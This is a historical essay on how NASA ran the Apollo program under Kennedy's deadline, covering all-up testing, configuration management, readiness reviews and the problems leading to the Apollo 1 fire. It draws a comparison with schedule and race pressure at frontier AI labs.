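# NASA's management of the Apollo program and schedule pressure at frontier AI labs

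## Background: the Moon deadline and today's AI labs

Project Apollo was the American program that put astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. It was run by the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the government's civilian space agency. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy had set a deadline for the first landing of the end of the decade. In January 1967 a fire in a ground test killed the crew of the first planned flight. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and landed on July 20, 1969, five months before the deadline.

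Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like Apollo's managers, they have to decide whether a system is ready when every week of delay has a downside for them. Schedule pressure is anything that makes delay bad for the people who judge readiness. It is called race pressure when it comes from the fear that a rival will get there first. Apollo's managers faced race pressure as well as other schedule pressure.

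### Why the Moon had a date

In the spring of 1961 the Soviet Union led in space. Its cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12, and within days an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. Alan Shepard became the first American in space on May 5, but his flight lasted 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, President Kennedy wanted a project that the United States had a strong chance of finishing before the Soviets. After talks with Vice President Lyndon Johnson, NASA Administrator James Webb and others, he settled on a Moon landing.

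On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon within the decade and returning him "safely to the earth". Safe return was part of the goal, so NASA could not achieve it by meeting the deadline at the expense of safety. Kennedy requested $531 million in new space money for fiscal 1962 and estimated that the program would need another $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five years. He said it would be better not to go at all than to go only half way.

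The engineers had not proposed the date. Robert Gilruth, who led the group building the first American crewed spacecraft, had told Kennedy beforehand that a landing might be possible but that he wasn't sure. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), Gilruth recalled Kennedy replying that they should go ahead and say a decade and do the best they could. Max Faget, later the head of engineering at the Houston center, recalled that nobody had worked out how to do the job in ten years before the President promised it. Both men were speaking in 1989, long afterward, but the flight record supports them, since the country had only 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience when Kennedy made the promise.

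Kennedy kept renewing the promise in public. In September 1962 he told a crowd of 40,000 at Rice University in Houston that the challenge was "one we are unwilling to postpone", as NASA's *60 Years Ago* recounts. But ten weeks later, at a White House meeting he secretly taped, he told Webb that the Soviet Union had made the contest "a test of the system" and, a minute later, "I'm not that interested in space." According to the Christian Science Monitor's *JFK White House recordings*, he wanted everything NASA did tied to "getting onto the moon ahead of the Russians."

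The Soviets, however, had not committed to a Moon landing by late 1962, and Washington had no solid evidence that they had a lunar program, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, a commentary on the tape. Kennedy had also looked for a way out of the race. He suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they fly a joint mission ten days after his speech to Congress, and proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963. The Soviets did lead in rockets, but they had not entered the race to the Moon for at least its first year and a half, and this did not reduce the pressure on NASA.

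On the tape, Kennedy and Webb argued about whether to go even faster. In October 1962, Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's manned space flight office, had drawn up a schedule that allowed a first landing attempt in the second half of 1967, more than two years before the deadline. He feared it would slip without about $400 million more. Webb refused to ask Congress for the money or, as Holmes then proposed, to take it from other NASA programs. Apollo needed some of those programs, such as the robotic craft that would survey the lunar surface. Webb also wanted Congress to trust NASA's budget requests, as the political scientist W. Henry Lambright explains in *Managing America to the Moon*. Holmes complained to the press and to Kennedy, who backed Webb. Holmes resigned in June 1963.

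Holmes had been right that the schedule was slipping. His successor, George Mueller, reviewed the program in the autumn and calculated that at its current pace the first landing might not come until 1971. In about a year, the program had gone from two years ahead of the deadline to behind it. To catch up, Mueller cut test flights through all-up testing, which means flying a complete rocket with every stage live from the first launch. NASA's commentary judges it unlikely that Holmes's $400 million would have helped, because the last piece to be ready was the lunar module, the craft that took two astronauts down to the surface, and its designers were held up by technical problems that money could not solve. That judgment was made with hindsight, but it fits the dates, since no module capable of landing existed until the summer of 1969.

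The public deadline also protected NASA's budget year after year, because no politician wanted to be blamed for missing it. In *Project Apollo* (2005), Robert Seamans, the agency's general manager for most of the 1960s, recalls how Webb would tell congressional committees that even a small cut would end the chance of a landing within the decade.

### Money, people and who did what

NASA's annual funding rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, which was 5.3 percent of all federal spending that year, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. At its peak, Apollo alone took 32 percent of the federal research and development budget, according to Seamans. The program cost $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Spending peaked in 1966, three years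 before the landing, so the money arrived while the hard design problems were still unsolved.

Lambright puts the Apollo workforce at 400,000 people at its height. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a total of 433,000, with 390,000 in industry, 33,000 at NASA's own centers and 10,000 in universities, and reports that the total had fallen by 190,000 by the year of the first landing. The great majority did not work for the government. Webb liked to point out that NASA spent 90 to 95 percent of its Apollo effort outside the agency.

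Three men ran the agency from Washington. Webb, a lawyer who had been President Truman's budget director, dealt with the White House and Congress. His deputy, the physicist Hugh Dryden, handled science and relations with other countries, and Seamans, an engineer, managed the daily work. Below them, the Office of Manned Space Flight, led by Holmes and then Mueller, controlled Apollo's schedule and budget and directed three field centers. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston was responsible for the spacecraft and trained the astronauts. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, led by the German rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, developed the Saturn rockets. The Florida center, which NASA later named after Kennedy, launched them.

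Companies built the hardware. North American Aviation built the command module, which was the crew's cabin, and the second stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the crew to the Moon. Boeing built the first stage, Douglas the third, and IBM the rocket's instruments. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance system. More than 500 contractors eventually reported to the Apollo program office.

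This was a new way of working for many NASA engineers, who had come from a small research agency and liked to build things themselves. Owen Morris, later chief engineer of the lunar module, remembered moving from jobs where he knew almost everyone to a program of tens of thousands, where communication was the hardest part. NASA also had to decide how closely to check its contractors when time was short. Marshall's engineers took apart each second stage that North American delivered and inspected every part, which nearly halted production. Webb told von Braun to stop, saying that NASA had to trust American industry. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, at the meeting that followed an engineer held up a rag and told Webb that this was the kind of thing they found inside. They compromised on a rule that NASA would spend 10 percent of its funding on keeping its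 own expertise and checking its contractors.

Webb deliberately built some rivalry into the arrangement. He gave the Washington office its own support contractors so it could stand up to the centers, kept the centers technically strong so they could stand up to industry, and sent personal consultants, whom he called "scouts", around the system to warn him early of trouble.

### Where systems management came from

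A program like this needed someone who knew the state of the whole machine on any given day, what it would cost and when it would be ready. NASA took its method for this, systems management, from the Air Force. Systems management means running a large engineering program through central control of design, cost and schedule together, with formal reviews at fixed points. *The Secret of Apollo*, by the historian Stephen Johnson, traces it to a bargain among four groups in the missile programs of the 1950s: military officers who wanted speed, scientists who wanted novelty, engineers who wanted a machine that worked, and managers who wanted predictable costs.

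Before the Second World War, the Army bought aircraft in steps. A company built a prototype, the Army tested it, the company built a corrected version, and production began only after another round of tests. People called this "fly before you buy". It did not work for ballistic missiles. Every test used up a missile, so the Air Force needed a production line before anyone knew whether the design was any good. The Air Force was also in a hurry, because in 1953 its scientific advisers expected that nuclear warheads would soon be small enough to put on a long-range missile, and they assumed the Soviets could do the same.

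In 1954 the Air Force made Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, its highest research priority and gave the job to General Bernard Schriever. He ran design, testing, production and crew training at the same time, a practice he called concurrency. Trevor Gardner, the official who championed the program, explained, "We have to buy time with money." Schriever hired second suppliers for some critical parts and started another missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed. He also needed fewer people who could stop him. When he and Gardner showed that building missile test facilities took 38 separate approvals, the Secretary of Defense replaced the whole chain in November 1955 with a single committee and one annual plan. By 1958 the time needed to start an industrial facility had fallen from 251 days to 43.

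Much of what Schriever cut turned out to be useful. His engineers agreed design changes in meetings and visits, often without updating the contracts, and costs ran far past the budget. Contractors and launch crews fixed faults on the missile without recording what they had done. When the Air Force investigated its failed launches, it found that in a number of them the missile on the pad did not match the drawings (Johnson 2002, *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*). In the late 1950s Atlas worked about half the time. In October 1960 the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that had received its first Atlas missiles a year earlier, reported "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target. The command had an interest in saying so, because it wanted more bombers and missiles competed with them. But an Air Force board that autumn also blamed inadequate testing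 and poor control of the missile's configuration, and a Senate inquiry the next spring found the test schedules too optimistic.

The Air Force kept overlapping the steps instead of returning to one at a time, but it added controls. The most important was configuration management, the rule that nothing in an approved design changes until a named authority has weighed the effect on design, cost and schedule and approved the change. Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis, who worked on the method, said in 1962 that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS."

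Colonel Samuel Phillips applied the rule throughout the next missile program, Minuteman, which finished on budget and on schedule. This is limited evidence for the method, because Minuteman burned solid fuel and so avoided the leaks and pump failures that plagued Atlas. The older liquid-fueled rockets are a better test. Atlas, Titan and Thor were all more than 90 percent reliable from the mid-1960s on, after the Air Force tightened its procedures, but by then they had also flown for years. The management changes probably explain a good part of the improvement, but the record doesn't show how much.

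After Holmes left NASA, Phillips came over from the Air Force to direct Apollo under Mueller. He brought a rule of thumb that fixing any one of cost, schedule and reliability would make the others worse. The President had fixed Apollo's schedule, and NASA could compromise very little on reliability because the missions carried human crews. Costs therefore had to rise, and Congress accepted this for most of the decade.

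### How an AI lab builds and releases a model

A frontier AI lab builds its product in a few broad stages, and the people who can delay each stage are not always the same. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a large body of text and other data, using many thousands of specialized chips over weeks or months. Senior executives decide when a big run starts. Engineers will stop a run for a technical fault, but pausing for any other reason is expensive because idle chips still cost money. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

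The lab then tests the model. Labs publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous abilities they test for and what they must do before training, using or releasing a model that has them. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, check, for example, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users. The testers usually report their findings and make recommendations, and the company's leaders decide what to do.

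A lab can use a model to work on its own code and research before releasing it to the public. This step, called internal deployment, is the one that the fewest outsiders can object to, because it has no launch date, no customer and often no announcement. Release usually means access through the company's own servers, perhaps for selected customers first, which lets the company restrict or withdraw the model later. If a lab instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A regulator with legal power over sales can delay a release, but its authority over internal use is less certain.

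In the Apollo program, the President set the deadline in a speech to Congress, NASA headquarters managed the schedule, the field centers inspected the work, and contractors built the hardware. An AI lab does all four jobs itself, and its deadline can move earlier whenever a competitor announces something better.

Comparing these cases raises two questions. How did NASA weigh a public deadline against engineering safety, and what did it change after the Apollo 1 fire showed that it had weighed them badly? How much of what NASA did can help companies that are racing each other?

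## How NASA managed Apollo, 1963 to 1966

In September 1963 John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, two veterans of NASA's manned space flight office, estimated that Apollo had a one in ten chance of landing on the Moon by 1970. Mueller had asked for the estimate soon after he took over, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program's spacecraft. No extra money was coming, so he had to save time within the existing program.

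Mueller started with the flight schedule. NASA planned four crewed flights on the Saturn I, the smallest of its three Saturn rockets, and Houston had asked whether three would be enough. Mueller concluded that none were needed. Marshall estimated that stopping the Saturn I after its tenth flight would save $280 million. Webb worried briefly that the astronauts would get too little practice, but Mueller pointed out that they would fly in Gemini, the two-man program before Apollo. That left NASA with two rockets to make safe enough for a crew, the Saturn IB for tests in Earth orbit and the Saturn V.

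### Washington takes control

Mueller told the three center directors that NASA could land on time only if headquarters had the final say over a single plan. Under Holmes, a management council of more than a dozen people had overseen Apollo. Mueller cut it to four: himself, von Braun, Gilruth and Kurt Debus, who ran the launch center in Florida. He also formed a group of the contractors' company presidents, because he thought they could press their own people to solve problems.

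Then Mueller divided his office into five parts: program control (which covered costs, schedules and design changes), systems engineering, testing, reliability and quality, and flight operations. Each center had to set up the same five. Formal orders still went down through the center directors, but a test engineer at Marshall could now talk to his counterpart in Washington every day. *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974) explains that people called the offices "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials. Mueller told Bilstein that he had found the centers too independent and wanted lines of communication that ran below their directors. Bilstein's account is favorable, since Marshall's Saturn V office had asked for a record of how it succeeded.

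The centers had resisted headquarters' involvement in their technical work before Mueller arrived. In 1962 headquarters hired General Electric to help fit the rocket and spacecraft together as one vehicle and to build the equipment that would check them out before launch. The centers welcomed the equipment but did not want a contractor telling them how to assemble a rocket. One General Electric engineer recalled that Houston's staff "considered us Headquarters spies", and Houston's Apollo manager warned the company in capital letters to do nothing without a work order from his office. Bellcomm, a company that AT&T had set up to give headquarters engineering advice, got a similar reception. John Mayer, whose group in Houston planned the flight paths, said his group had already been doing that work for two years. He also complained that Bellcomm was often out of date and that the centers lost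 time correcting what it told Washington.

Mueller knew that bringing in Phillips and about 20 other Air Force officers might make this worse, so he invited the three center directors to stay at his house and toured their centers before pressing them to conform. At Marshall, the laboratories that had designed von Braun's rockets since his Army days now had to support the new program offices. Arthur Rudolph, who ran the Saturn V office, made each of his staff offices write a plan of what it would do and how. His staff disliked the paperwork, but Bilstein reports that most of them came to accept it because writing the plans made them find conflicts early, even if they seldom looked at the plans again.

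### All-up testing

On October 29, 1963, Mueller told the three directors that "we can now drop this step-by-step procedure" of flight testing. Two days later he put the decision in a memorandum, which *Building Saturn* cites. Contractors would test every part thoroughly on the ground and deliver it to Florida ready to fly. NASA would then prepare each launch as if it were the Moon mission.

Mueller was giving up the stepwise testing NASA had used on the Saturn I. NASA had flown that rocket's first stage four times before adding a live second stage on the fifth flight, in January 1964. All four early flights succeeded, and Seamans judged that they had put off by two years any chance of speeding up the rocket's development. Testing the first two stages of the Saturn V the same way, with four flights for each, would have used eight rockets before a complete one flew. NASA might not have been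 so cautious again, but any version of the old method meant launching several incomplete rockets. Under Mueller's plan, the first Saturn V flew complete, and the third carried a crew.

The announcement startled the centers. Some of the engineers at Marshall had worked with von Braun since the 1930s, and they were used to building rockets themselves and testing them a piece at a time. They had good reasons to work this way. If each flight adds only one new stage, engineers know where to look when something breaks. If a complete rocket fails in its first minute, two stages and a spacecraft are destroyed before engineers can learn anything about them. Reporters raised another worry the day before the first Saturn V launch in November 1967, when they asked Seamans whether a crew could escape if the first stage exploded.

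Mueller argued that step-by-step flights were often a dead end. They had narrow objectives and used hardware that would never go to the Moon, so engineers learned little about the real mission even when a flight succeeded. He was also right that the program did not have time for a long run of partial launches before 1970. The rocket worked on its first flight, and Seamans recalls that von Braun's team was astounded.

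The change left NASA with more rockets and launch pads than it needed, because it had signed its contracts in 1961 and 1962 expecting to test step by step. It later used the spare rockets for the Skylab space station and a joint flight with the Soviet Union.

All-up testing also moved the risk to the ground, where the rocket's second stage had serious failures. In September 1965 a test version broke apart under load at North American's plant in California. In May 1966 another exploded during a pressure test in Mississippi and injured several technicians. These failures were expensive, but Mueller's plan depended on failures happening on test stands rather than in flight.

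### The price of going slower

Members of Congress and budget officials asked Mueller why he was in such a hurry. He answered that a slower program would cost more because it would have to pay its workforce for longer. *Chariots for Apollo* puts Apollo's funding in 1965 at more than $2.5 billion, or about $210 million a month. A six-month delay that kept even half of that spending going would have added more than $600 million. Mueller said he wanted to push without sacrificing reliability or quality, and he kept telling the centers to "get today's work done today - and some of tomorrow's work also."

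Mueller's argument and Phillips's rule that a fixed schedule drives up cost can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Hurrying adds spending on overtime and duplicated work, while waiting means paying people who have nothing to finish. The cheapest pace is somewhere in between, so Mueller was right only if Apollo was moving at that pace or slower. The second stage is evidence that parts of the program were moving faster. When that stage fell behind, Rudolph concluded that it had been badly underfunded, and he spent heavily on overtime, extra staff and more research.

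The argument put engineers who worried about safety in an uncomfortable position, because asking for three more weeks of testing now also meant asking for more money.

NASA's managers also worked hard to make delays visible. Seamans introduced trend charts, which plotted a project's expected launch date each time someone estimated it. The line stayed flat if the date held, and climbed a month for every month that passed if the project was getting no closer to launch. Whether a project looked late depended on the schedule its chart started from. Gemini was originally due to finish in June 1963 and flew its last mission in November 1966, but Seamans counts the program as early because it beat the schedule NASA set after renegotiating the contract.

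Rudolph's office tracked the Saturn V with a computerized network of about 90,000 events at factories and test sites around the country. The system was costly, and it missed at least one parts problem on a first-stage test vehicle. Richard Smith, who later held Rudolph's job, said that it usually ran behind events and that people could manipulate it "to avoid exposure of real problems." Marshall dropped it around the time of the first Saturn V launch. Rudolph relied more on a simple rule that each chart on his control room walls had to carry the name of the person who could answer for it.

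### Following one change

A schedule is of little use if the design keeps changing, and Apollo's design changed constantly. Phillips responded with configuration management, which he had used on Minuteman. It begins with a baseline, the approved description of a system at a given moment, and every later change is judged against it.

Suppose an engineer working on the Saturn V's third stage at Douglas Aircraft finds in 1966 that a valve sticks in the cold and wants to replace it with a stronger, heavier one. (The valve is invented, but Bilstein describes the process for changing a part.) Douglas must first write an engineering change proposal that describes the new valve and explains why the old one won't do. Marshall's policy was to approve only mandatory changes, so it would probably reject a valve that was merely better.

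Next, Douglas checks whether the new valve affects other organizations' hardware. NASA kept interface control documents, which were drawings and written agreements that fixed how one organization's hardware connected to another's, and every party had to agree before anyone could change one. Aaron Cohen, the Houston engineer in charge of them, told Seamans that he had negotiated more than a thousand. If the new valve needs more electrical power, or a bolt now sits where the second stage has a pipe, Douglas has to warn the organizations whose hardware is affected.

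Who decides on a proposed valve change depends on what it affects. If it affects only the third stage, the proposal goes to the change board of the project office that runs that stage. If it affects another contractor's hardware, the proposal goes up to the Saturn V program office. If it affects another center, for example because the spacecraft must change too, a panel of engineers from both centers reviews it. When the panel can't agree, the question goes to a review board under Phillips in Washington.

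Whichever board gets the proposal must consider weight, cost and schedule. Each extra pound in the third stage reduces what the rocket can send to the Moon by roughly a pound. The cost is that of the new valves, drawings and tests. For the schedule, the board must find out which stages have already left the factory, whether workers must open them up, and what else has to wait while they do.

Testing makes this harder. George Low, who ran the spacecraft program in Houston from 1967, starts from the premise in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that any change is undesirable because it voids all earlier test and flight experience. A new valve has passed no tests, even if the old one passed them all. NASA's rules therefore required engineers to certify hardware again after any change in its design or manufacture, and the time needed to certify a new valve also counts against it.

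The board's chairman then decides. On Low's board in Houston, the directors of the center's main technical groups and the contractors' program managers all gave their views, but Low, the program manager, made the decision alone. At the top of the system, Phillips signed a directive for each decision on the overall Apollo specification, according to *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, NASA's report on the investigation into the 1967 fire. Once a change was approved, Marshall's staff had to get the new drawings to everyone it affected. They also had to know exactly which valve was in the rocket that reached Florida and be able to trace a failed part to its source.

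Low's board recorded 90 meetings between June 1967 and July 1969, at which it considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. It rejected few because Low's staff had already screened out most proposals not essential to flight safety. The board gave a small piece of plastic inside the astronauts' ballpoint pen the same technical scrutiny as the command module's new hatch. Low later found few decisions, if any, that he would have made differently. His assessment is weaker evidence than the board's records because he was judging his own board after a successful landing.

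The system worked much less well at first. Houston had set up a change panel in 1963, but the spacecraft's design was still changing so much that the panel had little authority. Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft program there, created a stronger board late in 1964 and published its rules in March 1965. A month later North American had finished only 526 of nearly 4,000 drawings for Block II, the version of the command module that would go to the Moon. Two of the earlier Block I craft, which could fly only in Earth orbit, were three and six weeks behind schedule.

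Many of the changes were optional. Shea complained that when engineers had to change one thing, they took the opportunity to change others. At Honeywell, which supplied control equipment, he found that half of the Block II stabilization and control circuitry was new and only a fifth was identical to Block I. He thought many of the changes were justified, but by then removing the others would have taken longer than keeping them.

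NASA caused some of the trouble itself. In November 1965 Alan Kehlet, North American's Block II manager, explained to a NASA review why a test vehicle was four weeks late. Workers lacked details for bonding parts together because nobody had settled where the wires would run. That decision was held up by late circuit diagrams, which were late because somebody had not defined a system. Kehlet blamed both NASA and his own project office. NASA's *Phillips Report* recounts that Phillips reviewed the company's whole performance late in 1965 because the spacecraft and the rocket's second stage were both behind schedule and over budget.

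All of this was expensive. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, thought configuration control had been extremely fruitful for Apollo, given the program's size and the consequences of failure. He warned that the same effort on a smaller budget could cost too much to be worthwhile.

### Six reviews between the drawing and the launch

Change control kept the design on paper in step with the design in the factory. NASA also needed fixed points at which someone had to say that the design was good enough to go on. In August 1965 Mueller and Phillips laid down six, which *Chariots for Apollo* lists in order:

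1. At the preliminary design review, engineers examined the basic design while the detailed work was still going on.
2. At the critical design review, they checked specifications and drawings before the company released them to the factory.
3. At the configuration inspection, inspectors compared the finished hardware with its drawings and confirmed the tests it had passed at the factory. NASA repeated this for any vehicle that departed significantly from the basic design.
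4. The certification of flight worthiness established that each rocket stage or spacecraft module was complete and qualified to fly.
5. The design certification review covered the whole design of the spacecraft and rocket, with the test record of every stage, module and subsystem. Every agency and contractor with a major part in the program took part.
6. The flight readiness review, in two parts before each flight, confirmed that the hardware and the ground facilities were ready. After it, NASA began sending out support forces around the world.

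The last of these is a readiness review in the strict sense, a formal meeting at which listed conditions must be met or openly waived before a flight goes ahead.

The critical design review for the Block II command module took three weeks in November 1965, after separate reviews of the module's parts had run from February to August. For each system, the company presented the specification's requirements and then its engineers' design.

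Phillips chaired the committees that oversaw all the key reviews. The most important approval came from Mueller's management council, which served as the certification board for the whole design. Its four members signed a document that cleared specific missions to carry a crew.

At lower levels, engineers signed for the parts they knew. *Apollo Experience Report* (Brendle and York, 1974) reproduces the forms for the command module. For each subsystem, the manager in Houston and a reliability specialist signed a statement that it was ready for launch, and the contractor's engineering, quality, reliability and test staff signed their own. The NASA form had a space for exceptions, so an engineer could sign and still list what was wrong. Each open problem went on a separate sheet, with a recommended fix and the step that had to wait for it. The contractor had to answer in writing, and a board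 of senior managers ruled on the answer.

Those forms date from 1967 or later. Until then, North American had set the agenda for reviews of its own spacecraft. NASA's engineers could raise problems they found in its report, but the company decided what to present. NASA did not take over the agenda until it was about to accept the first command module that would carry a crew into space.

### What two clean flights can show

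Because NASA used all-up testing, the Saturn V flew only twice before it carried a crew. Even two complete successes would have been too few to show statistically that the rocket was reliable.

If a rocket has the same chance of failure, p, on every flight, and one flight does not affect the next, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a failure rate is ruled out with 95 percent confidence if it would produce n flights without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After two flights without a failure, that rate is about 78 percent.

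| Flights without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Engineers had plenty of reasons besides the flights to expect the Saturn V to work, and nobody thought it would fail three times out of four. The table shows only how little statistical evidence the flights added. It also weakens one objection to all-up testing, because even ten flights of partial or complete rockets without a failure could not have ruled out a disaster on one flight in four. Extra flights were useful because engineers learned from them, and the second Saturn V flight revealed faults that the first had not.

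The formula also assumes that the rocket stays the same. NASA changed its rockets and spacecraft between flights, and on Low's premise, earlier flights don't count toward a changed vehicle's record.

NASA set reliability requirements, and Houston divided them among the parts of the spacecraft, but NASA gave up on proving by tests alone that the hardware met them. It tested two production units of most items, one to its design limits and the other through the wear of a full mission. According to Levine and McCarty's *Apollo Experience Report* (1972), a statistical demonstration would have needed at least 15 to 20 times as many test articles. If that meant 30 to 40 units of each item, a perfect record would still have left room for a failure rate of 7 to 10 percent. NASA had good reason to save the money, but it had to rely on engineering judgment to conclude that the hardware was reliable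 enough.

It based that judgment on several kinds of evidence, one of which was margin. A test unit had to withstand the equivalent of five rounds of factory testing, a launch-site checkout and two complete missions, although the unit that flew would ideally face each only once. The command module and its attached service module needed more than 700 of these certification tests, and the lunar module more than 500.

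Margins help only if engineers know which conditions are hardest on the equipment. A lunar module radio passed its test in a near-perfect vacuum, but engineers then found that its bay would hold a trace of gas, in which some electronics are prone to electrical discharge. The radio failed when they retested it at this higher pressure, though it was the gentler condition. They fixed the fault by sealing the radio under pressure.

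NASA also tested every flight part for bad workmanship. Low reports that about 5 percent of components failed when shaken and about 10 percent failed when heated and cooled, although their makers had considered them ready to install. He thought that without these tests NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first crewed landing when he wrote. The results support him on the faults the tests caught, but a component that passes alone can still fail when connected to others, so NASA went on to test whole spacecraft.

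Engineers also looked for failures that had not yet occurred in tests. They went through the design part by part, asked how each part could fail and with what consequences, and added a backup where a single fault could lose the mission. The method depended on someone acting on the findings. In October 1965 Owen Morris, then Shea's chief of reliability, listed 71 possible failure points in the command module that North American had evidently done nothing to remove.

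### Safer, or easier to keep on schedule?

Mueller and Phillips's defenders say that their methods made Apollo safer. The Atlas failures support this view, since configuration management targets mismatches between hardware and drawings. Low adds that his board became the place where astronauts, flight controllers, doctors and designers debated changes together. Others now had a chance to object before an engineer's improvement to one part endangered another.

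The other view is that these were mainly tools for enforcing a schedule. In the scheme Phillips described, set out in *Management Philosophies as Applied to Major NASA Programs* (Dannenberg, 1974), managers controlled schedule, cost and technical performance. Safety came under performance and was not a separate variable. The reliability office, one of Mueller's five, reported to the same program director as the people who kept the schedule. The four men who certified that the design was safe for a crew also had to get a crew to the Moon by 1970. Apollo had little independent review, meaning assessment by people who do not answer to the managers responsible for the schedule.

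Specialists could advise but not stop the work. Even after the fire, when a materials board in Houston questioned a decision about a cable, Low reminded its spokesman that the board could only recommend. According to the account of that exchange in *Race with the Decade*, Low then sent all such exceptions to his own control board and afterward to Phillips.

Before 1967, the methods were only partly successful at keeping the program on schedule, though they did help managers see trouble coming. When the rocket's second stage was getting into difficulty, Rudolph's program control office warned of danger signs while the project manager insisted that progress was adequate. The control office was right, but the stage still fell months behind.

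The record supports the claim about safety for faults that came from parts that did not match the drawings, poor workmanship, or changes whose effects nobody had traced. It gives much less support where the approved design was dangerous. In a May 1963 specification, headquarters told designers to minimize the fire hazards of a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Configuration management could show whether a command module matched its drawings, but somebody at a review had to ask whether the drawings met that instruction.

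## The warnings and the Apollo 1 fire, 1965 to January 1967

From November 22 to December 6, 1965, Phillips led a NASA team reviewing North American Aviation at its plant in Downey, California. The review went deeper than those by earlier NASA teams, according to *Moonport*, a history of NASA's Florida launch center. A core group judged the company as a whole, while five smaller groups looked at planning, contracts, engineering, manufacturing and quality. NASA picked people who already knew North American's two late programs, the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage, including Rees from Marshall and Shea from Houston. The review was not independent, because Phillips and Shea were themselves responsible for the schedule that the company was missing.

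### What Phillips found at North American

On December 19 Phillips and Mueller each wrote to Lee Atwood, North American's president, and Phillips enclosed the team's notes. Much of the evidence was a list of missed dates. North American had rescheduled the first firing of a complete second stage five times, delaying it by more than a year in total. The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew and the one NASA needed for vacuum tests on the ground were also more than a year late.

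These delays had built up while NASA was reducing the work. NASA had revised the spacecraft schedule several times and cancelled seven spacecraft and test models that were due by the end of 1965. The company now expected the smaller program to cost more than the larger one.

The team blamed the way North American planned. Each department in its space division defined its own tasks and set its own schedule and budget, and program managers directly controlled less than half of the labor on their programs. When work fell behind, the company rewrote the plan, so nobody could use the plan to see that the work was late. "Plans are changed to reflect performance," the team wrote in the notes, which NASA has published. North American had changed the second stage's manufacturing plan five times in three months.

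According to the notes, engineers were also not following the configuration management procedures that the company had agreed with NASA. Drawings came out late, incomplete or wrong. The factory shipped equipment with thousands of hours of work left to do, and the company's inspectors passed many faults that NASA's inspectors then caught.

The notes and the two letters were only partly a safety warning. They don't mention fire, the oxygen in the cabin or the safety of the crew. The closest they come is a remark that late and compromised testing might leave NASA without fully qualified spacecraft for the lunar program. Phillips thought the division had too many people and would do better work with fewer. Mueller suggested removing senior staff who weren't contributing, and told Atwood that his one purpose was "to carry out the Apollo Program on schedule and within planned costs."

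Even so, some of the findings bear on safety, because if a company doesn't know exactly what it has built, nobody can be sure what is inside the cabin. But if North American had fixed every item on the list, the cabin would still have been designed to hold pure oxygen and a lot of nylon.

NASA did not threaten the company with serious penalties over the findings. The team recommended converting the spacecraft contract to new incentive terms as planned, though it advised waiting to convert the second-stage contract. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy later suggested, in an addition to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), that North American may have felt that NASA had no other contractor to turn to. Their guess is plausible, since a new contractor would have had to start the command module again with four years left before the deadline.

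Phillips went back to Downey for a week in April 1966. He did not withdraw his conclusions but told Atwood that the company was moving in the right direction. Webb apparently did not learn of the review's written findings until after the fire.

### The condition of spacecraft 012

While Phillips's team was in Downey, workers there were fitting out spacecraft 012, the command module NASA had chosen for the first crewed Apollo flight. They began building it in August 1964 and finished assembling it in March 1966.

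The design reviews for Spacecraft 012 came late. North American and NASA held the preliminary design reviews between November 1964 and January 1965, when the structure was already under construction, and the critical design reviews in February and March 1966, as final assembly was ending. In August 1965, when the spacecraft had been under construction for a year, Mueller and Phillips set out a sequence in which the critical design review came before the factory got its drawings. Workers would have to correct any design mistake found in the 1966 reviews on a nearly finished spacecraft.

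NASA accepted the spacecraft in August 1966 with a list of unfinished work, and it reached Florida on August 26. Mueller and the center directors certified the design on October 7, again subject to a list of open items.

After the fire, investigators could not establish from the records how many items had been open when North American delivered spacecraft 012. According to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the company had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders (instructions to change or correct something on the craft) at delivery. It released another 623 orders afterward, and 22 of those were still missing from the configuration records on the day of the fire.

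John Williams, who ran spacecraft operations at the launch center and sat on the board, explained the 22 unrecorded orders to senators in April 1967. North American's engineers in California were still changing the design while technicians in Florida tested the craft, and new orders took time to reach the records in Florida. Williams expected fewer such orders on later spacecraft, since this was the first that would carry a crew. His explanation is reasonable, but it means that NASA had no exact record of spacecraft 012.

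Much of this resembles what Phillips had described a year earlier.

| Phillips's review, December 1965 | Spacecraft 012, August 1966 to January 1967 |
|---|---|
| Factory shipped hardware with thousands of hours of work left | 113 significant engineering orders not done on delivery |
| Company told to keep a current list of open problems | Number of open items on delivery unknown |
| Engineers not following agreed configuration procedures | 22 engineering orders missing from the records |
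| Poor workmanship, and faults that company inspectors missed | Badly installed wiring, and a wrench socket left beside it |

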